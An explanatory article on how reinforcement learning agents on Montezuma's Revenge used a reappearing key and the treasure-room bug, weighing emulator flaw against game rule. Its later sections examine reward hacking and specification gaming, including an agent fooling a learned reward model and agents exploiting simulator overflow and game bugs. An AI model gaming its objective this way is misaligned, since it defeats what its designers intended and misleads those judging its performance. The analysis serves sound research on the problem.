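# How agents playing Montezuma's Revenge exploited flaws in the game and its emulator

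## What is Montezuma's Revenge, and how is an agent scored on it?

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a platform game that Parker Brothers published for the Atari 2600 console in 1984. Three decades later it became a standard test in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. Researchers adopted the game because most of the agents they tried on it scored close to zero. In 2018 two programs set records on it, and both did something their developers had not foreseen. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes an OpenAI agent that learned from one recording of human play and then used a key that reappears. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a search program from Uber that found the "treasure room curse", a bug that lets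 a player stay among the treasure and keep collecting it. Readers need to know the rules of the game and the software that connects the agent to it to judge what, if anything, was broken in each case.

### The fortress and its treasure room

The player steers an explorer named Panama Joe through the fortress of the Aztec emperor Montezuma, where each room fills one screen. Robert Jaeger wrote the original game. AtariProtos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, a collectors' page, credits the firm Wickstead Design with the Atari 2600 version, while Atarimania's *Montezuma's Revenge* names Henry Will IV as its programmer. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. Joe dies if he falls too far or touches a skull, snake, spider, lava pit or one of the force fields that switch on and off. A sword kills one creature, and a torch lights the dark rooms. After dying, Joe restarts where he entered the room,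 with one life fewer.

Locked red, blue and white doors divide the fortress, and each needs a key of the same colour. Besides earning points, keys determine which rooms the player can reach and in what order. A key stays in the inventory until the player uses it, according to the publisher's rulebook for the versions on other machines, Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984).

Each level leads to a treasure room. According to AtariProtos, the floor there gives way after a few seconds and drops Joe into the next level, and he keeps the jewels he has collected. In the rulebook for the other versions, the player also advances automatically when time is up. Each jewel is worth 1,000 points and new ones keep appearing, so the time limit keeps the number of points earned in the room small.

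The speedrun archive TASVideos lists three levels in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the game continues after the third. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, every later level is nearly identical to level three, apart from the score on the screen and the timing of hazards. A player who has mastered the third level can keep scoring until their lives run out without breaking any rule, so a very high score is not in itself a sign of an exploit (a way of gaining score that the designers or the experimenters did not intend).

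### From points to reward

A reinforcement learning agent starts by acting more or less at random. When a series of actions leads to a reward, which is a number, training makes the agent more likely to act that way again, so it can learn the game without anyone explaining it.

For Atari games, the number comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), research software for testing one agent on many games (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2013). The agent receives the screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sends back one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The game runs at 60 frames a second, but most agents choose an action about once every four frames and hold it in between, so they make about 15 decisions a second.

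The reward is normally the change in the on-screen score. If $S_t$ is the score after step $t$, then

$$r_t = S_t - S_{t-1}$$

and the rewards of a whole game add up to its final score. Training methods usually alter this sum a little. They discount later rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its value, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and the agent comes to prefer points that arrive soon. Many also keep only the sign of each reward, in which case a 1,000-point gem counts for no more than any smaller gain. The result that researchers publish is still the plain total of points.

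That total doesn't record how the agent earned the points. A gem adds 1,000 whether Joe takes it within his allotted time or long after he should have left the room. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) warned that score is not necessarily an indicator of progress in AI, because in some games an agent can maximise it by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. ALE does let experimenters end a game after a set number of frames, a feature its makers added for games such as Tennis, in which an agent could play for ever by never serving.

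### Why the first key is so hard to find

Trial and error works only if random play stumbles on a reward now and then. In Montezuma's Revenge the first reward is the key in the first room, and Salimans and Chen break the way to it into five steps:

1. get down the first ladder;
2. get down a rope;
3. get down a second ladder;
4. jump over a skull;
5. get up a third ladder.

Suppose that random play manages these steps with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The numbers are invented, but the multiplication is the point:

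$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.00002$$

The whole sequence therefore succeeds in one attempt in 50,000, even though each step succeeds at least one time in 20. For $N$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the agent needs about $1/p^N$ attempts, which grows exponentially with $N$.

Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once every half a million steps. If a step is one decision lasting four frames, an agent acting randomly would need about nine hours of play to get a single key. The key does nothing until Joe carries it back across the room to a locked door.

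Researchers call rewards like these sparse. They are hard for ordinary agents such as DQN, the learning program with which DeepMind reached human-level play on many other Atari games. DQN explored by following what it had learned so far and occasionally taking a random action. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues calculate is about 38 days of continuous play. Brute-force search is also impractical. With 18 actions available at each of 60 frames, looking one second ahead means simulating about $18^{60}$, or $10^{75}$, steps.

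This made the game attractive to researchers studying exploration, which is how an agent seeks out situations it has not met before. Progress is easy to see in the rooms an agent reaches and the points it scores, and an agent that explores poorly scores nothing. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, called it perhaps the hardest game in ALE. They gave their agent a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen, and within 50 million frames it learned to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points, the highest published score at the time.

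### Where a fault can lie

The agents in these experiments played through three layers of software. The innermost is the game program, the code from the original cartridge, which sets the rules, places the keys and counts the points. It runs inside an emulator, software that imitates the Atari 2600 on a modern computer. The outer layer is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which uses an open-source emulator named Stella. According to the 2013 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, ALE sends the agent's joystick movements to the emulator and the screen back to the agent, reads the score and works out whether the game has ended. Odd behaviour can start in any of the three layers, and tracing it to each one requires different evidence.

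Playing the cartridge on a real console tests whether a behavior comes from the game program. If the same thing happens there, neither the emulator nor ALE can be the cause. The behavior may be a bug, or it may be an undocumented rule that the programmer intended and the experimenters didn't know about. Telling the two apart requires evidence of intent, such as a line in the manual, the programmer's own account, or a routine in the code that plainly exists to produce the behavior.

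An emulator flaw shows up when the same game program, given the same inputs, behaves differently in Stella than on the console. Seeing the behaviour in Stella alone can't show whether the emulator is at fault, because a bug in the game program would look the same there. If a second emulator behaves differently, that suggests an emulator flaw, but either emulator could be the one in error. Any such comparison also requires identical copies of the game program. TASVideos lists checksums for the Atari 2600 version, which are short fingerprints that two people can use to confirm they have the same file.

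A fault in ALE could make the reward differ from the change in the on-screen score, or end an episode (one complete run of play, from reset to end) while the game was still going. Such a fault would disappear if the game program ran in Stella without ALE. ALE can also restore the game to an earlier state. Behaviour that occurred only after a restore, and never in an unbroken game from the start, would suggest a fault in the save-and-restore function or in the emulator underneath it.

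### A game without chance

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and in ALE, repeating the same actions from the same starting state produces the same outcome, frame for frame. The position of the skull in the first room depends only on what has happened so far, though it may look unpredictable to a newcomer.

ALE can save everything relevant about the current game, including the contents of memory, the registers and the address counters, and restore it later. An experimenter can therefore place an agent right in front of a key repeatedly without replaying the game up to that point, which isn't possible with a cartridge and a console. Both the OpenAI agent and Go-Explore used saved states in training.

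Determinism is a problem for testing because an agent can score well by memorising a list of button presses, without ever looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude program, the Brute, which repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. In an earlier comparison it had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

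Researchers commonly add noise in two ways. The older method is random initial no-ops, where the test begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, usually up to 30. The game's timers advance during these actions, so a memorised sequence meets the skull in the wrong place. The game is still deterministic after that, however, and programs like the Brute still perform well.

Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues introduced, disturb the whole game. At every frame there is a probability $\varsigma$ that ALE executes the previous action again in place of the new one:

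$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has chosen and $A_t$ is the one the game receives. The usual value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25. If an agent holds each choice for four frames, its new action is delayed by at least one frame a quarter of the time, and the game never receives it with probability $0.25^4$, or 1 in 256. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current ALE documentation, 0.25 was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no lag. At this setting, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. ALE adds the randomness, so the game program and the emulator run as before.

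Not every experiment uses sticky actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists the probability of a repeated action as 25% in the v5 versions of the games and zero in v4, so two scores on Montezuma's Revenge can come from different tests. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent given random starts can still trigger a game bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and they give Q\*bert as an example. Sticky actions disrupt that timing, though an exploit that tolerates a few frames of delay could still work.

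## How did an agent trained from one demonstration come to use a reappearing key?

Random play almost never reaches the first key, so Salimans and Chen recorded one long game of their own and had their agent practise from saved points in it, first near the end and then further and further back. The agent could take any route that scored at least as many points over the rest of the game as the recording did. It settled on a route that used a reappearing key, which the human player had not done.

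### Learning the game backwards

Later papers call this method the backward algorithm. It needs a demonstration that holds the full state of the game at every step, along with the player's actions and the points they earned. One moment in the demonstration, $\tau$, serves as the current starting point, and at first it lies at the very end. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Many copies of the game load saved states from the demonstration, at $\tau$ or slightly before it.
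2. In each copy the agent plays on from there until the episode ends, choosing its own actions.
3. The program counts how many of these runs at least tied the demonstrator's score over the same part of the game. If 20% or more did, it moves $\tau$ to an earlier moment.
4. A training method called PPO uses what happened in the runs to adjust the agent's neural network.

Training stops when $\tau$ reaches the start of the game. By then the agent plays the whole game without any help from the demonstration.

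Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general-purpose method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO makes an action more likely if that action led to more reward than expected, and it limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update.

The test in step 3 is a comparison of two sums. A run that starts at time $\tau^*$ succeeds if

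$$\sum_{t \ge \tau^*} r_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t \ge \tau^*} \tilde{r}_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the agent earns at step $t$ and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the reward the demonstrator earned at that step.

To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of it and needs a single jump. Once it makes that jump reliably, its starting point moves back to halfway up the ladder that leads to the key, then to the point before the skull, then to the rope, and finally to the place where every game begins. At each stage the agent has to learn only a short stretch, because it already knows how to play the rest.

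The 20% threshold is low, since the starting point moves back even if four in five runs fall short. The agent still practises the later parts of the game, because a run from an earlier starting point normally has to pass through them again.

Salimans and Chen's network uses recent frames as well as the current one, but a reset would leave it with no earlier frames to use. So before each run, the program feeds it a short stretch of the demonstration leading up to the starting point. The program leaves that stretch out of the training data, so the network never learns from the player's own actions. The demonstration supplies starting points, this context and a score to match.

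In 2016, Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea proposed restarting Atari agents from states in a demonstration, but they did not work backwards from its end. Salimans and Chen report that working backwards was vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried moving the starting point back on a fixed schedule, but found that on a game as hard as Montezuma's Revenge, they had to wait until the agent succeeded from one starting point before moving to an earlier one.

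The agent was trained from one demonstration because recording human play takes effort. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes a version that uses several demonstrations. A search program produces them with little effort, and the algorithm picks one at random at the start of each episode.

### A cliff walk of 20 steps

A toy problem shows how much exploration the method saves. In the blind cliff walk, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) devised in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, an agent moves along a line of $N$ states. In each state, one action takes the agent to the next state and the other drops it off the cliff, which sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it choose the right action in another.

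An agent that picks actions at random gets all $N$ of them right with probability $2^{-N}$. With $N = 20$,

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

so it needs on the order of a million steps before it sees its first reward.

Now give the agent a demonstration and start it one state from the end. It has to get one action right, which it will do within a few attempts. Then start it two states from the end: it has one new action to find, and it already knows the other. Salimans and Chen estimate that each state takes roughly $N$ steps to master, and there are $N$ states, which makes

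$$N \times N = 20 \times 20 = 400$$

steps in all. These are rough magnitudes and leave out constant factors, but the gap widens quickly. For a cliff of 40 states the figures are about 1,600 steps with the demonstration and about a trillion without.

Salimans and Chen tested this pattern by counting the steps that a standard learning method needed to solve the walk with 95% probability, averaged over 20 random seeds. The count grew quadratically with $N$ when the agent started from demonstration states and exponentially when it always started from the beginning.

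Unlike the cliff walk, which has only one correct sequence of actions, Montezuma's Revenge offers many routes to points, so an agent can score without doing what the demonstrator did. The agent also rarely returns to exactly the states in the recording, partly because Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration with a different number of frames per action than the agent uses, and partly because the agent's choices are somewhat random. It may enter a room a second sooner or later than the player did and find the skull somewhere else.

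The agent therefore has to cope with situations that only resemble the ones it practised from. The method worked well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen could not get it to work for the full demonstration. Because the agent's run does not match the demonstration exactly, it can also reach a place at a different time from the player and find things there that the player did not.

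### The run that scored 74,500

Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novice players, recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Expert players have reported more than ten times that score without such tools, so the demonstration left the agent plenty of room for improvement.

The agent trained for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, each running eight copies of the game (1,024 in total), and played about 50 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a paper's frame count includes every frame the emulator produces or only those on which the agent acts, usually one in four. The 50 billion frames amount to about 26 years of continuous play if Salimans and Chen counted every emulator frame, or more than a century if they counted only those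 on which the agent acted.

The finished agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, higher than any previously published result. It scored 3,000 points more than the demonstration and took about three minutes less. When Salimans and Chen deliberately disturbed the agent's actions, its average score was far lower.

This account comes from one trained agent. Each attempt took two weeks on 128 processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent the method is from one run to the next. According to the notes that accompany the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), some runs on Montezuma's Revenge never converged on a working agent, and the one that did needed a restart from a saved checkpoint halfway through. So nobody knows whether other successful runs would have found the same key, or how often.

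### Minute 4:25

In OpenAI's video of the 74,500-point game, the agent plays as the demonstrator did for much of the game. At 4:25, enough time has passed for a key to reappear, and the agent uses it to take a different course from the demonstration. The video runs at double speed, so this happens nearly nine minutes into the game, with about three minutes left to play.

Nothing like this happens in the demonstration. Salimans and Chen say they had not known the game could do this and call it a feature of the game, whereas the code notes attribute it to a flaw in the emulator. They do not identify the room, the colour of the key or the door it opened. In general, opening a locked door uses up a key, so a player who finds a second one can open a door that would otherwise have stayed shut, or open the same doors in a different order.

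The demonstration had no example of this use of the key, but the agent could still learn it because the backward algorithm trains it on score. PPO reinforces actions that led to more points than expected, and the success test compares the agent's total with the demonstrator's. Neither requires the agent to go through the same rooms or pick up the same things as the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator earned 20,000 points (an invented number) between some moment and the end of the game. A run that follows the same path from that moment but misses a 1,000-point jewel earns 19,000 and counts as a failure, but a run that picks up an extra key, goes through another door and earns 20,000 counts as a success. If the second run earns 21,000 instead, PPO makes the detour more likely next time.

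The agent still had to come across the key, and the moving start probably helped. Salimans and Chen don't report when in training the behaviour first appeared, so this account is a reconstruction. The agent began many attempts from each starting point, a short distance from everything near that part of the player's route. Starting from the beginning of the game, it would have needed minutes of flawless play to get there. From a nearby starting point, a few unplanned steps could be enough to reach the key, provided that it had already reappeared or did so while the agent was around.

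The training encouraged those unplanned steps through PPO's optional entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varying its actions, which Salimans and Chen had to tune carefully. With too much randomness, the agent made too many mistakes to reach the required score from the start of the game, but with too little it stopped trying alternatives and learned nothing more.

A key is also an awkward thing to learn about, because much of its value comes later, when it opens a door and there is something behind it. How much the agent gains from a delayed reward depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. According to Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, most Atari agents used $\gamma = 0.99$. The OpenAI code used values between 0.999 and 0.9999. Take a jewel worth 1,000 points that the agent reaches one minute after picking up a key, which is 900 decisions later if each lasts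 four frames. At the moment of picking up the key, the jewel counts for

$$1000 \times 0.99^{900} \approx 0.1$$

points with the usual setting. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it counts for about 406, and with 0.9999 for about 914. An agent with the usual setting would have had almost no reason to fetch a key for the sake of a jewel a minute away. This one did.

The reappearing key looked like any other key, and using it led to points as before, so the agent could use it without recognising anything unusual.

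### Would an imitating agent have used the key?

Other researchers were training agents on human play of Montezuma's Revenge at about the same time, and most rewarded the agent at least partly for playing like the human. Whether such an agent could have learned to use the key depends on how much the game's score counted in its training.

At one extreme, behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the player's action from the screen and ignores the score. An agent trained this way has no reason to pick up a key that its demonstrator left alone. It also plays very poorly. Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018), in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, cite an earlier experiment in which cloning human games of more than 30,000 points produced an agent that scored 575. Small errors take a cloned agent into situations the player never met, where it has no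 example to follow and makes more errors.

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained an agent to follow a video. They had no record of the player's button presses, so they first trained a network to recognise the same situation in videos with different colours, sizes and picture quality. Then they placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of one video, about one a second, and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 each time its screen matched either of the next two checkpoints.

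Under that last condition, an agent that takes a short cut and rejoins the player's path ten checkpoints further on gets no more reward for imitation unless it goes back, because the only two checkpoints that could earn it a reward are both behind it. An agent trained on this reward alone would therefore lose reward if it used a reappearing key to open a different way through the fortress.

With imitation as its only reward, this agent averaged 37,232.7 points. When Aytar and colleagues added the game's score to the reward, the average rose to 58,175.1. Game points could then, in principle, pay for a detour, but the agent still had a strong incentive to stay on course. Aytar and colleagues observed that it learned to time its jumps over enemies better while continuing to follow the expert's path. (Salimans and Chen list the method at 41,098 points in their own comparison. Their agent's 74,500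 is higher than any of these figures, although it is the score of one game and not an average.)

Salimans and Chen also contrasted their work with the other DeepMind project, which is harder to class as imitation. Pohlen and colleagues trained an agent to predict how many points each action would eventually bring, and added a penalty whenever it failed to rate the expert's action above all others by a set margin. They applied the penalty only to the expert's best game. The agent averaged 29,384 points against the expert's 34,900, and in its best game it equalled the expert's score in less time. Removing the penalty hardly changed performance, but removing the demonstrations entirely made it collapse on games with sparse rewards. The recordings seem to have helped mainly by showing the agent where to find points, much as the demonstration did for Salimans and Chen's agent.

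The difference between score-seeking and imitation is therefore one of degree, and Garmulewicz and colleagues turned it into a dial. They trained an agent on the sum of two terms, which in outline is

$$L = L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expert}}$$

The agent improves the first term by earning more points and the second by choosing the expert's actions more often. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. Intermediate values worked best. When $\lambda$ was small, the expert's games gave too little guidance, and when it was large, the agent fit those games so closely that its own play suffered.

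Garmulewicz and colleagues trained their agent on 14 expert games, all confined to the first level. At the best settings it averaged 27,052 points and could continue into the second level, for which it had no examples. In some games it exploited a previously unreported bug to score more than 100,000 points, and once 804,900. The average excludes those games. Rewarding the agent for resembling an expert did not prevent an exploit that no expert had shown it, because it was still rewarded for scoring points.

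Imitation is more practical in one respect, because an agent that follows a video or a list of expert moves can start every game from the beginning. The backward algorithm required Salimans and Chen to restore the emulator to any moment of the demonstration, but it did not limit their agent to a novice's level of play. They argue that optimising the score directly makes the method more robust to a poor demonstration and lets the agent find solutions that the demonstrator had not considered. Their clearest example is the reappearing key.

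### How much the key was worth

Salimans and Chen say the agent outscored the demonstration by picking up more diamonds along the way. They don't attribute the higher score to the key, which they mention separately and only as something that let the agent proceed differently.

The agent outscored the demonstrator by 3,000 points, or 4%. Three extra jewels, at 1,000 points each, would account for the difference. If they lay on the route that the key opened, much of the gain came from using the key. But the agent may have collected them elsewhere, and the key may only have changed its path or saved some of the three minutes by which its game was shorter. The two final scores aren't enough to determine how many of the 3,000 points came from the key.

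## Was the reappearing key an emulator flaw or a rule of the game?

OpenAI's researchers gave two incompatible explanations for the reappearing key. In the notes that accompany the code, OpenAI wrote that the agent learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear. In their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen called the reappearance "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The evidence suggests that the game program, not the emulator, makes the key reappear, but it doesn't show whether the programmer intended this.

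### Two accounts of one event

OpenAI created the code repository on 4 July 2018, the day it published its blog post about the agent, and last updated it on 22 November, before the paper came out. The code notes therefore can't be a response to the paper.

Much of the passage is the same in the code notes and the paper, including the extra diamonds and the time of 4:25 in the video. But Salimans and Chen changed both the cause and the description of how the key returns. In the code notes, the agent makes the key reappear, which suggests that something it does triggers the return. In the paper, the key comes back after enough time passes, and the agent only has to be there to take it. Under the paper's account, but not necessarily under the code notes', a player who stays alive long enough should see the key again.

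Salimans and Chen give no reason for the change and describe no test. They did correct another technical point between the July blog post and the December paper. The time needed to learn a sequence of $N$ actions grows linearly with $N$ in the post but quadratically in the paper. The new wording about the key may have come from the same revision. It deserves more weight because it is later and more specific, but it is still an assertion.

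### Why the emulator is the less likely cause

The game program uses certain bits of memory to record whether Joe has taken a key, and the emulator handles those bits like any others. For a key to return, the game program normally has to change that record. An emulator flaw would have to make one instruction go wrong in just the right way to restore a key, while leaving the game playable for 12 minutes. That is possible but unlikely.

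One known emulation problem with this cartridge is much cruder than a reappearing key, because it stops the game from running at all. The program takes up 8 kilobytes, more than the Atari 2600 can address at once, so the cartridge switches sections of code in and out using Parker Brothers' own scheme. On the AtariAge forum, Atarius Maximus (2005) asked why a modified copy of the game wouldn't run. The answer was that the emulator had to be set to the right switching scheme.

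A fault in ALE's save-and-restore function is easier to rule out, at least for the game in the video. The finished agent played from the start of the game, so it had not restored a saved state before the key reappeared.

### Evidence from the manual, the players and the code

If the game program brings the key back, the behaviour is either a bug in the game or an undocumented rule. Atarimania hosts eight scanned pages of instructions for the Atari 2600 version. A sentence there about returning keys would settle the question, but Salimans and Chen don't cite the manual. AtariProtos describes the cartridge's coloured keys and doors but doesn't mention keys returning.

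The Atari Compendium lists other oddities that players have recorded, such as the treasure room curse, the fact that a player can finish without the torch, and a screen with an exit that nobody can reach. To investigate that exit, Luc Pycke used Stella to place Joe on the far side of the screen and found an invisible wall there. The list doesn't mention a returning key, but this is weak evidence either way, since players might not think an ordinary rule worth listing and could easily miss a bug that takes minutes to appear.

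Speedrunners study games frame by frame, but their runs may be too short to show an item coming back. In *Submission #6408*, DrD2k9 (2019) collected every item in three levels using BizHawk, a different emulator. A judge called feos extracted the level maps from the game and checked the run against them. Neither DrD2k9 nor feos reports an item coming back. However, the run lasts 5 minutes and 36 seconds, an average of less than two minutes a level, whereas the agent's key returned nearly nine minutes into its game. If an item takes several minutes to return, a fast player would finish the level before seeing it happen.

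The same problem affects a remark on TASVideos by Lobsterzelda, another speedrunner. Lobsterzelda said the number of items outside the treasure rooms was finite, but had just submitted a run of about three minutes.

Lobsterzelda's notes on the levels suggest why a programmer might have wanted keys to return. Two locked doors block the way to each treasure room. After leaving the first room, the player has to find two keys for them, and the level contains three. A player who used keys on the wrong doors could get stuck. A key that came back after several minutes would let that player continue, and the wait would be too long to help anyone who was playing well. Nobody has shown, however, that the programmer made keys return for this reason.

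The key may also reappear by accident. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, so programmers often packed several facts into one byte. While checking DrD2k9's run, feos gave Joe a torch by setting a single bit at one memory address. If the game records collected keys in a similar way, a counter that runs past its limit or an instruction that writes to the wrong address could bring a key back.

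The code itself would be better evidence than any of this. Atarius Maximus attached a commented disassembly, a translation of the cartridge's machine code into human-readable instructions, to the 2005 forum post. When Joe dies, the part quoted in the discussion subtracts one life, checks whether any are left and chooses what the game should do next. A rule that returns keys should have a similar routine that counts down and then puts the key back. If the key instead returned as a side effect of code written for another purpose, that would suggest a bug.

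The comments in the disassembly can't by themselves show what the programmer intended. They seem to have been written by someone reconstructing the program, since some are guesses with question marks, including one that marks an instruction as possibly redundant.

### A test that would decide it

Neither Salimans and Chen nor the players report having looked for the key on a real console. Testing the paper's explanation would take three steps:

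1. Run the game in Stella without ALE. Take a key, use it on a door, wait somewhere safe for at least ten minutes and go back. Try this with each key in the level.
2. Repeat whatever brought the key back, using an original cartridge and console.
3. Find the byte of memory that records the key, and set Stella's debugger to stop the game whenever the program writes to it.

The first two steps test whether the emulator is the cause. If the key doesn't reappear on the console, that is evidence against the emulator only if the same play makes it reappear in Stella. The debugger would then identify the instruction that restores the key, and the surrounding code should show whether that instruction is part of a deliberate routine. A forum member called stephena gave Atarius Maximus similar advice on finding the code that counts lives, recommending Stella's memory search and its command for trapping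 writes.

Waiting might fail if the key's return depends on something else, such as leaving the room at a particular moment. An experimenter could then use the trained agent, which OpenAI released for download. The agent chooses its actions with a little randomness, so it might need several games before it used the key again. Replaying its recorded actions in ALE would then reproduce the event every time, and the experimenter could remove actions one by one to find which mattered.

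### How the emulator story spread

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, collects cases in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its entry for the key repeats the claim about a flaw in the emulator, cites OpenAI's July blog post and credits Ramana Kumar with the example. A bracketed note adds that the key may be an intentional feature of the game "rather than a bug" and links to a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

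The entry therefore records that forum users questioned the emulator explanation, but not that Salimans and Chen had dropped it themselves. The word "bug" in the note is also ambiguous. It could mean a fault in the emulator or in the game program, and the entry's main claim would be correct only if the fault were in the emulator.

OpenAI's original sentence about the emulator also still appears in at least one of the 44 copies of the code repository that other programmers had made by January 2025. Readers will find different explanations of the key depending on whether they start with the code, the list or the paper.

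### Is it reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna treats it as one kind of specification gaming. In the introduction to her list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she reserves that broader term for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. DeepMind (2020) describes the problem as an agent exploiting a loophole "at the expense of the intended outcome". By these standards, behaviour that surprises an agent's developers counts as reward hacking only if they also failed to get something they wanted.

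Salimans and Chen wanted a high game score and welcomed new ways of reaching it, so the agent succeeded by their standard whether the key came from a rule of the game or an emulator flaw. But researchers care about the score because it is supposed to reflect skill at a difficult game, and points that depend on something outside the game are poor evidence of that skill.

This reply is most persuasive if the key came from an emulator flaw, because the agent would then have used a route that no player on a real console could take, making comparisons with human scores less fair. Krakovna's list includes a clear case of this type from 1998, when Robert Feldt evolved a program to land simulated aircraft. The program created forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned it a perfect score. That flaw produced the score directly, whereas Joe still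 had to carry the key to a door, survive the rooms beyond it and pick up the jewels there. The key would therefore be a mild example even if it came from an emulator flaw.

Another entry in the list describes a plainer hack in the same game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent using a learned reward model instead of the game's score. The agent found an action that looked as if it would lead to grabbing a key, and the model rewarded it even though the agent never got the key. Salimans and Chen's agent, by contrast, took a key that was real at least within the game program, and the reward matched the score on the screen.

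If the cause is a game bug, anyone with the cartridge could use it. Speedrunners often exploit such quirks. DrD2k9 and Lobsterzelda both let Joe die on purpose to leave rooms faster, and DrD2k9 also saves time by stepping onto a ladder for a single frame. Their community accepts these tricks as skilled play.

Some game bugs do make the score meaningless, however. Krakovna's list includes a Q\*bert agent, trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues in 2018, that triggered a bug in the first round. The game didn't advance to the second round, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million. The treasure room curse is similar, since the player gives up the rest of the game for an endless supply of gems. The key, by contrast, opens a door and lets the player carry on. Using it would be an exploit if it came from a bug, but calling that reward hacking would stretch the term.

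If the key reappears because of an undocumented rule, the charge of exploiting a flaw is weaker still, though keeping to the rules isn't a complete defence. Krakovna also lists a simulated footballer who was supposed to beat a goalkeeper one-on-one. The player instead kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it back in, and the player then had a clear shot. That is legal, but it avoids the skill the exercise was meant to test. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, a player is supposed to find keys and choose which doors to open.

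It is still unclear whose intentions count. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, the standard is whether a system behaves as its designer intended. Here the programmer designed the game and the experimenters designed the training. If the programmer wrote the rule that makes the key reappear, only the experimenters hadn't planned for it, because they didn't know about it. Counting that as reward hacking would mean also counting any other useful discovery the agent made before they did, even though they hoped their method would produce such discoveries.

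## Why did Go-Explore keep collecting treasure in a room it could not leave?

Go-Explore keeps the highest-scoring route it has found to each place in the game. In most rooms the points soon run out, but new gems keep appearing in the treasure room, so once the program had found a way to stay there, it could keep finding higher-scoring routes to the same spot. Some of its many saved games were stuck there permanently, but the program as a whole was never trapped, because others could still go on to the next level.

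### A search built on saved games

Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that two problems, detachment and derailment, held back the earlier programs that gave an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Detachment can happen because the bonus for a place shrinks with every visit, so an agent that explores half of one area and then wanders into another may have no reason to go back to where it left off. Derailment can happen because an agent keeps trying random actions on its way back to a distant room, and one of these is likely to stop it from getting there. They compare the older methods to searching a house with a flashlight, and Go-Explore to switching on the lights in one room after another.

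Go-Explore stores the places it has reached in an archive, which at first contains only the start of the game. Its exploration phase then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell, meaning a group of similar game states, from the archive. The choice is random, but some cells are more likely than others.
2. Restore the saved state of the game that belongs to that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous action.
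4. Check every cell that the game passes through on the way. Add it to the archive if it is new, and replace the stored route to it if the new route is better.

For each cell, the archive stores the full list of actions from the start of the game, the saved state, the score and the length of the route. A route counts as better if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) outlined the same loop, including replacing a lower-scoring route with a higher-scoring one, when they announced the method in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

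A burst of 100 actions takes 400 game frames, or a little under seven seconds of play. Exploration stops early if Joe dies. The program does not learn to play in this phase. It has no neural network yet and only records successful button presses. The second phase, robustification, trains a network to repeat the solutions despite random disturbance.

Restoring saved states greatly reduces the number of game frames the search needs. In the version without domain knowledge (facts about this game that the experimenters build into the search), the runs that solved the first level took an average of 640 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues calculate that these runs would have needed about 33 billion if the program had replayed each route from the start of the game.

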